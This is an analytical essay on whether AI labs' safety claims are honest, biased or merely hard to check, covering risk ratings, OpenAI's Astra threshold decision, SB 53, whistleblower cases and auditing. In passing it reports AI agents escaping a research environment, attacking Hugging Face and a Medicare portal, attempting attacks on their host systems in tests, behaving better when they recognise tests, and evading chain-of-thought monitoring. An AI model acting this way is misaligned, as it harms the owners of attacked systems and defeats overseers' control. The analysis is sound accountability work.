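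It is hard to say whether the July rating was wrong, or even how much the risk estimate changed afterward. The estimate rose tenfold in three weeks if "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, but only doubled if they meant 1% and 2%. Proving that the July rating was knowingly false would take evidence that, in July, the people who issued it privately believed the risk was higher. An email from August would not be enough, because they had new information by then.

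Raising the rating went against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is some evidence of candour, though less than it may seem, because the incidents were already public and an unchanged rating would have been hard to defend. The higher rating also did not lead to a pause. In the same report, Anthropic concluded that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed its stated safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

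Bias can enter such judgments through the interpretation of tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's interpretation of some experiments that the model failed. In one 24-hour study, which cost $10,000, the model sat idle for eight hours. Mowshowitz objected that a smart user would have stepped in, fixed the problem and tried again, so the failure revealed little about what the model could do with a capable user.

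His objection resembles the problem of the test rig, except that a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring when the model fails, while a test for product faults is reassuring when the product passes. Testers who would rather the model not cross a threshold have little reason to ask whether it failed because the test was badly set up, and they can overlook that possibility in good faith.

### A threshold decision: Astra

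OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it decided that Astra had reached that level.

One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion partly on expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. The words "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, and a company looking for an excuse could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI instead accepted a label that required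 stronger safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

OpenAI's other main judgment, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", favoured release. In a set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. With production safeguards off, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

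Those percentages are facts that an outsider with access to the model and the tests could check, but whether they are good enough is a judgment. The model did not refuse the remaining 8.5% of requests, so OpenAI was relying on other safeguards, such as automatic monitoring, to stop them. A score of zero, like a red team's failure to find anything, is also inconclusive. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still pass all 100 of 100 independent tests about one time in twenty.

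Models may also behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September that models were getting better at recognising tests, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. If Astra recognised the tests, its behaviour in them would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even if OpenAI counted the results honestly.

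### A forecast: reaching the "High" level "soon"

Labs' forecasts are easiest to check when they concern capabilities. On 23 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "soon" reach the "High" cybersecurity level, one below Critical (quoted in HackerNoob.tips, 2026). In February, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High.

Altman was right within weeks, but the forecast was hard to get wrong because "soon" has no deadline and OpenAI decides when a model has reached the level. He may also have already seen test results for the model, in which case his forecast was closer to a statement of fact. Having such results would also make a lie easier to prove, since investigators could compare a forecast with the results the forecaster had at the time.

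Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that an AI-driven swarm of hijacked computers could take over the internet in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. If this doesn't happen within a year, he can say that he only called it possible. His warning could be scored if he had given a probability, though a single forecast would still show little about his judgment.

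The direction of any bias is also harder to guess for a prediction than for a risk judgment. A lab may want to play down the danger of the model it sells now, but it also has a reason to exaggerate what its next models will do, because fast progress attracts investors. Even a sincere prediction that AI will become dangerously powerful can be good publicity.

### A commitment: holding back until models are safe

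After Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei promised that the company would not speed up training and deployment until it had enough confidence in the models' safety and in human control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. The promise was insincere only if he didn't intend to keep it when he made it. If Anthropic speeds up next year, that won't prove he lied, because the company may say, perhaps truthfully, that it has become confident enough. Anthropic itself judges whether it is confident enough, so bias could lead it to speed up too soon while sincerely believing it had kept the promise.

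People can also be too optimistic about their own future conduct, like the students who sincerely expected to finish their theses three weeks earlier than they did. A lab that promises to pause may mean it, but then come to see the danger as smaller when a competitor is about to release a better model.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, accused four companies of "moving the goalposts". The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The public record looks the same whether a company meant its pledge and later changed its mind or never meant it. Companies can also have good reasons to revise their pledges. OpenAI, which is rewriting its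 framework, pointed out that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Narrower commitments are easier to check. Anthropic had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by later models, and on 10 February 2026 it published a report for Claude Opus 4.6. That day it also corrected its description of the promise in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The card had said "all future models", but the promise covered "all future frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anyone could compare the correction with the original promise and see that the wording matched. But the promise's scope depends on the word "frontier", and Anthropic has some freedom to decide which models count.

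### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share sales that could break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which fell below their initial price in early trading on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

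A public share price makes the stake easy to see. An employee with $1 million of shares, whether a safety researcher or a salesperson, loses $100,000 if postponing a release lowers the price by a tenth. A catastrophe could harm her far more, but it is uncertain and may be years away. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about the largest danger by listing "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, but anyone who holds shares still has a financial stake in how that danger is judged.

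It is harder to find out whose stakes affected a particular decision. *Path to Astra* attributes OpenAI's conclusions to "we" and doesn't name the people who reached them. A reader can't tell from the post whether the people who considered the safeguards sufficient owned shares, or whether anyone involved disagreed. An outsider trying to allow for bias would learn more from how many shares the few people who approved the release held than from the average holding across the company.

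### Strong stakes and little feedback

AI labs gain from giving reassuring answers about catastrophe, and they rarely find out whether those answers were right. In the grid that sorts forecasts by incentives and opportunities to learn, their claims therefore belong in the same category as forecasts for one-off concert halls, where both deception and delusion are likely.

Suppose a lab says that each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of no catastrophe after 20 models is 82%, compared with 98% if the lab's figure were correct. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the figure is right rather than ten times too low, and the first clear evidence that it is too low might be a catastrophe.

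Labs learn much faster about smaller failures. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". The company soon admitted "this was the wrong call", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Many people use such models every day, so flaws in ordinary conversation quickly become obvious.

Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face fall between the two. They are near misses that labs can learn from without a catastrophe, and Anthropic raised its risk rating partly because of them. But near misses help only if someone notices them, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach about two months late, by searching old runs. People also have to interpret them correctly, which NASA officials failed to do with the eroded rocket seals.

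### Employees who think the danger is greater

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported on debates inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources told her that the labs' unreleased models were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety.

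The disagreement resembles the one between NASA's engineers and managers, but Feynman had probability estimates from both groups and could compare them with the record of earlier rockets. Mills's sources gave no probabilities, and there is no long record of cases similar to future models.

Suppose employees put the risk of a release at 10% and executives publicly defend a figure of 4%. If the executives believe 4%, at least one group is mistaken. If they privately believe 10%, they are deceiving people. The executives might instead openly accept 10% and consider the risk worth taking, perhaps for medical advances or to stay ahead of China, both of which lab leaders have cited. The two groups would then disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and nobody would have to be lying or biased.

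The employees' complaints fit more than one of these explanations, since executives who are "out of touch" have a mistaken belief, while those who choose profits over safety may fully understand the danger. Public statements don't show which explanation is right either, because some leaders have sounded alarmed. In September, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

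The report is still good evidence that informed people inside the labs disagree about the danger, so readers should not take a company's published judgment as a consensus of its experts. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes their warnings more credible. But the two dozen sources are a small, self-selected group when the labs employ thousands, and some of them work elsewhere. Worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and those who study dangers for a living may overestimate them as sincerely as executives underestimate them.

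### Accusations of deceit and of bad judgment

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, comes closest to alleging deceit. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, he called the reasons they said they had been given "probably pretextual". He thought the reasons were weak, and they differed from person to person even though all three were fired at the same time. OpenAI later said there had been a more serious breach of trust but did not specify it. If Wiblin is right, OpenAI misrepresented why it fired people, which is different from misrepresenting a risk. He also thinks many people at the labs genuinely want to do the right thing.

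Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He singled out Anthropic because it had talked so much about safety. His charge emphasizes incentives more than intentions, and it is compatible with both lying and coming to believe a convenient conclusion.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, criticises the labs' judgment. Writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process for assessing danger was "breaking down" and not on track to judge Claude Opus 5 reliably. A process can fail like this without anyone lying. His complaint doesn't show that Anthropic's stake caused the failure, because time pressure or difficult tests could also have caused it.

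The labs replied to Mills mostly by describing what they were doing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

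The delay is better evidence than the promise because the company had to give something up to wait. OpenAI can likewise point to its two-week pause in some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack. A company that privately thought the danger was trivial would have less reason to make such a sacrifice, although it might do so to protect its reputation before a share sale. But a delay shows only that the company took the risk seriously enough to wait that long. Executives might have paused for two weeks whether they believed the risk was 4% or 10%.

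## Legal penalties and whistleblower protection for AI labs' risk claims

A lab that publicly defends a 4% risk while its executives privately believe 10% may be breaking the law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from misleading people about catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The law gives employees who report danger or violations some protection from retaliation.

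### Sincere but unreasonable statements

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Only large developers face the Act's fines, so a smaller lab could break the law by lying about catastrophic risk and not be fined under it.

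The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

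The ban has an exception for any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because of the word "and", a lab that has made a false or misleading statement needs to meet both conditions:

| | Reasonable on the evidence | Unreasonable on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab believed it** | Exempt | Not exempt |
| **The lab did not believe it** | Not exempt | Not exempt |

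SB 53 can reach some sincere self-serving bias, which penalties for knowing falsehood cannot. A lab may not be exempt if its testers inspected the test rig only after bad results, even if they sincerely concluded that the risk was low. The exemption does cover a lab that tested its model carefully but missed a danger that no competent tester would have found. The honest directors who won *Derry v Peek* might have lost under such a rule if a court had thought their confidence unreasonable.

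Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and he would still have to show that the lab's belief was unreasonable. To do that, he would need to know what evidence the lab had. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. But a lab writes its own summaries, and the Act doesn't specifically require it to list the test results it discarded.

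He would also need someone to interpret the evidence. If every lab discarded failed tests the same way, the lab could argue that it had acted like any reasonable developer. The best witnesses would be an employee who objected at the time or an outside evaluator who saw the same results. The Act doesn't specify who must prove that the exception applies. If a court put that burden on the lab, as courts often do when a party relies on an exception, missing records would hurt the lab's case more than the state's.

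The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows how legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' objections. They added an exception for honest, careful estimates that prove wrong, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The exception is easy to defend, because without it honest labs could be fined for every such estimate.

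The lower penalty is harder to defend as a deterrent. If one lie in three is detected, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than about $333,000. Even the smallest company that could face the fine earns more than $1 million a day. A lab that repeats a false claim in several documents might commit several violations, and the publicity could cost it more than the fines. But the fine alone is small compared with what a lab could gain by releasing a major model a month earlier.

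SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the types of incident it defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In the other type, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach of the Australian Medicare portal at least 29 days before the company told the agency. That delay would have broken the 15-day rule only if the breach met one of these definitions.

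### What OpenAI's framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Soon afterwards, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had violated its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53. According to Fortune's report at the time, the group argued that the framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, once a model reached High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

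OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to act by itself over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It planned to clarify the wording and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, did not find the wording ambiguous.

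OpenAI could have meant the narrower rule from the start. Its staff could also have noticed that the safeguards would be inconvenient, reread the text, and sincerely found the narrower reading more natural. Or they could have known that the framework required the safeguards and used the ambiguity as an excuse. The company could have published the same explanation in all three cases.

Dated records might help to distinguish these explanations. An email that described the narrower rule before the tests would support OpenAI's account. If nobody had mentioned that rule until the model scored High, self-serving bias or deception would be more likely, though the records might not show which. OpenAI later interpreted an ambiguous threshold against its own commercial interest when it classified Astra as Critical. That is some evidence of general good faith, but not of what its staff thought in February.

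The exception for sincere and reasonable statements may not have helped OpenAI if the Midas Project was right about the framework. SB 53 separately requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and the exception covers only statements. A lab that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore owe a penalty for failing to follow it. But the lab writes the framework, so it can reduce this risk by making fewer or vaguer promises. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

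California sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rely on violations of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53. Filing the suit did not settle which reading of the framework was correct.

### Demands for OpenAI's records

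After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials started asking what the company had known. California opened a formal investigation in August. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by several attorneys general and refers to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", whereas California's lawyers describe agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. Internal records would show which description is accurate.

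According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the subpoena produced little. OpenAI allegedly gave the state public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it did learn from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

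If the description of the documents is right, the state had almost none of the internal messages that could reveal a reporting gap. OpenAI disputes the wider accusation of secrecy. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

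The state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it tested models under close monitoring in secure environments. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Staff may have known the assurances were false if they ignored the signs, but may have sincerely believed the assurances if they missed the signs.

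California may not have to decide whether OpenAI deliberately deceived the public or sincerely believed its own claims, because a practice can be "fraudulent" under the state's unfair competition law if it is likely to deceive the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office nevertheless alleges that OpenAI chose to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Even if that is true, OpenAI could have sincerely believed that its controls would contain the models.

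The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants civil penalties, which the unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. It would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but a court might count each person who received a misleading assurance as a separate violation. In discovery, the state's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents it withholds.

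Members of Congress have had to rely more on persuasion. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats ask Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists. The letter does not oblige the company to answer. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two co-authors, cites a complaint that OpenAI had refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer of the company.

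### Who may report what, and to whom

Employees may be able to tell officials what a company's documents leave out. Under SB 53, what an employee can safely report depends on her job:

| Who | What she may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| **A "covered" employee**, responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
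| **Any employee**, under California's general whistleblower law | A violation of law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

In both cases she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, which requires only a good-faith belief. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates, and each quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

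The right to report danger is useful to a dissenter who thinks her colleagues are sincerely wrong. If she works on safety and has reasonable cause to think that a model poses a catastrophic danger, she can tell the Attorney General without accusing anyone of lying. An employee outside the safety team has to allege a violation, but a published risk claim can violate SB 53 even if the people who made it believed it. She could therefore report that the claim was materially misleading and unreasonable without alleging that anyone had lied. If the company has published nothing misleading and broken no other rule, she has nothing to report under SB 53.

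The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this ability to challenge misleading safety claims one of the Act's main achievements. It also argues that reports of danger could be better informed if only safety staff can make them. But it criticizes the Act for not protecting an employee who reasonably fears that a model will kill 49 people, or one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Someone who can't estimate the toll that precisely may decide that speaking up is too risky. Contractors and outside evaluators aren't protected either, although labs often use them to look for dangerous behaviour.

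Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". She argues that its definition of a covered employee makes people wait for dramatic harm before they can report. That seems too harsh, because the definition depends on an employee's responsibilities, and a covered employee can report a danger before any harm occurs. Her point about uncertainty is stronger. The law leaves unclear which employees are responsible for "addressing" a risk and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, so an employee may have to risk her job before a court settles these questions.

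The two analyses also differ about remedies. Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't spell out compensation such as back pay. According to the Institute, a whistleblower who sues can claim damages, although the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. The damages are more likely than the fine to reassure an employee with valuable shares.

The Act makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard suits cases of mixed motives, because the employee can win without proving that her manager lied about his reasons. He may sincerely think he dismissed her for poor judgment, but her report may have influenced him without his noticing.

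### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes their disagreement with the company. The three worried that new model designs would make it harder to read a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while solving a problem. Researchers use these notes to detect misbehaviour, and had used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

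On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, the company dismissed all three.

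OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

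The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he said that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

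Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. He told the Journal he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes him as saying he believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

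The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the disappearing messages, which could have shown whether the researchers leaked anything, may be gone. Losing them would make it harder for OpenAI to prove its accusation and for the researchers to disprove it. OpenAI may also have been sincerely worried about leaks but investigated its critics more readily than other staff.

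California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so the researchers would need a specific legal protection. SB 53 might cover warnings they gave to superiors at OpenAI. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, and Korbak raised concerns internally about whether METR would get enough access. As safety staff, they were probably covered employees. A court would still have to decide whether they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation. A warning that future models will be hard to monitor is related to, but falls short of, evidence that a particular model may kill more than 50 people by escaping control.

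The researchers have a weaker claim over their conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. If OpenAI proved that it would have dismissed the researchers for those conversations alone, it could win even if their internal warnings had also contributed to the dismissals. The letter they published on 8 October can't have caused the dismissals, because it came after them. Luskin notes that the researchers might also be able to sue under a California rule against dismissing employees for reasons contrary to public policy.

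The dismissals could make other people less willing to speak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has a stake in the dispute and was relaying what others told him, but the fear is plausible whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators. Employees who don't know which conversation led to the firings may avoid permitted conversations too. A specific written rule about what they can share with evaluators would reduce that danger.

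### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

Investors can also sue over misleading risk claims, and they have more ways to do so now that Anthropic has listed its shares. SB 53 leaves these suits to other laws because it doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage.

Anthropic now faces liability under section 11 of the Securities Act, the law at issue in *Omnicare*, for what it told investors when it offered its shares. If a lab's registration statement said that its model passed all 200 safety tests when it had failed ten, the author's sincere belief in the number would not protect the company. Investors would find it harder to challenge a statement that the lab believes the risk is low.

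Damages can be much larger than fines under SB 53. For example, if a lab sold 50 million shares at $100 each and the price fell to $80 after the public learned about the failed tests, the buyers could claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The lab could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes. The early fall in Anthropic's own shares left some buyers with a loss but doesn't show that anyone misled them.

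Anthropic's prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity", so investors would find it difficult to argue that the company had hidden the general danger. But the federal appeals court for California has held that describing a risk as something that might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. A lab that warned that its models could break into other companies' systems would have a weak defense if it knew that they had already done so.

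Investors would find it harder to sue over what a listed lab publishes later, such as a system card, the report on tests and risks that accompanies a new model. They would usually have to rely on the general ban on securities fraud, which requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless. A false statement of fact that came from sincere self-serving bias could therefore go unpunished in a system card, but not in a registration statement. Investors also have no claim if a misleading statement endangers the public but does not affect the value of their shares.

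Listing also brings Anthropic's employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections. The Act would protect an engineer who reported that the company had hidden failed tests from shareholders, but not one who warned only that a model was dangerous. OpenAI had not listed its shares when it dismissed the three researchers.

Anthropic also faces a different kind of lawsuit. The Russian trade site Sostav reports in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* that the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI. The non-profits want the companies to suspend AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control their systems. That case is about whether the companies' conduct is safe, so it may not depend on whether anybody lied about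 the risk.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates the largest AI developers. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it protects contractors as well as employees and covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person.

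The European Union has stronger penalties. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could owe up to $300 million for a careless answer as well as for a lie. Like SB 53, this rule covers both deception and carelessness, but it applies to information a regulator has requested, while SB 53 also covers what a company tells the public.

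US Senator Charles Grassley proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As Luskin describes the bill, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who disclose an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, and would set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration, while SB 53 permits such agreements. Such a law would have given the three OpenAI researchers a clearer claim only if their concerns counted as a vulnerability or violation and they had raised them with a recipient the law recognised.

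If Congress barred states from regulating AI, California could lose both SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its protection for people who report danger, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

In September 2026, the Trump administration favoured voluntary commitments. Koch describes a White House accord, signed by OpenAI's president among others, in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks such a promise may still face penalties under SB 53 for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, as long as Congress leaves the state law in place.

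## Outside evaluators and internal review at AI labs

Labs that signed the White House accord promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A lab could keep that promise by paying a consultancy to read one of its documents, or by giving outsiders desks, laptops and access to its internal systems. A reassuring verdict would be much stronger evidence in the second case, so readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors saw.

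*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its dozens of authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models and would probably get more work if audits became routine.

### Four levels of assurance

| Level | What the auditor examines | What she takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
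|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Much of what the company tells her | The best existing practice |
| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company tells her | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| **AAL-3** | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
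| **AAL-4** | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out material deception | Nothing that could conceal a material deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab rates a model's risk as "low" because the model failed a test for a dangerous ability. At AAL-1, an auditor might repeat the test and read the lab's description of how it was set up. She could notice that the model failed only because a tool had crashed. But she would rely on the lab's word that it had run no other tests, and her verdict would mainly concern that one model.

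At AAL-2, an auditor might also read internal test logs, interview the testers and examine how the company supervises the models it uses internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

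At AAL-3, the auditor would check much of what she had assumed, such as whether the logs were complete. At AAL-4, she could rule out any company deception large enough to affect her conclusions.

Deception is hard to rule out because a company can deceive by leaving things out. An auditor can confirm from a genuine log that a test took place, but can't rule out other tests using only documents the lab chose. That would require evidence the lab can't edit, perhaps an independent record of what its computers ran. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should see how a company allocates its computing power, along with its training processes, governance records and the insides of its models. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI developers in general, and want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund the research that the top two levels require.

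The audits feasible now are therefore better at correcting sincere bias than at catching lies. OpenAI has described outside assessment mainly as help with honest mistakes, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" among the benefits.

### Who pays the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, though they do not demand an immediate end to the practice. In the meantime, they would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and impose standard contract terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also require a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors. Someone who has just left a lab may be as reluctant to criticise it as someone who hopes to join.

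They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the board that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for financial auditing. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. An auditor with many clients would then have more to lose from a lenient report than from displeasing one client.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would work like the central fund that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat, as long as someone other than the labs assigned the work.

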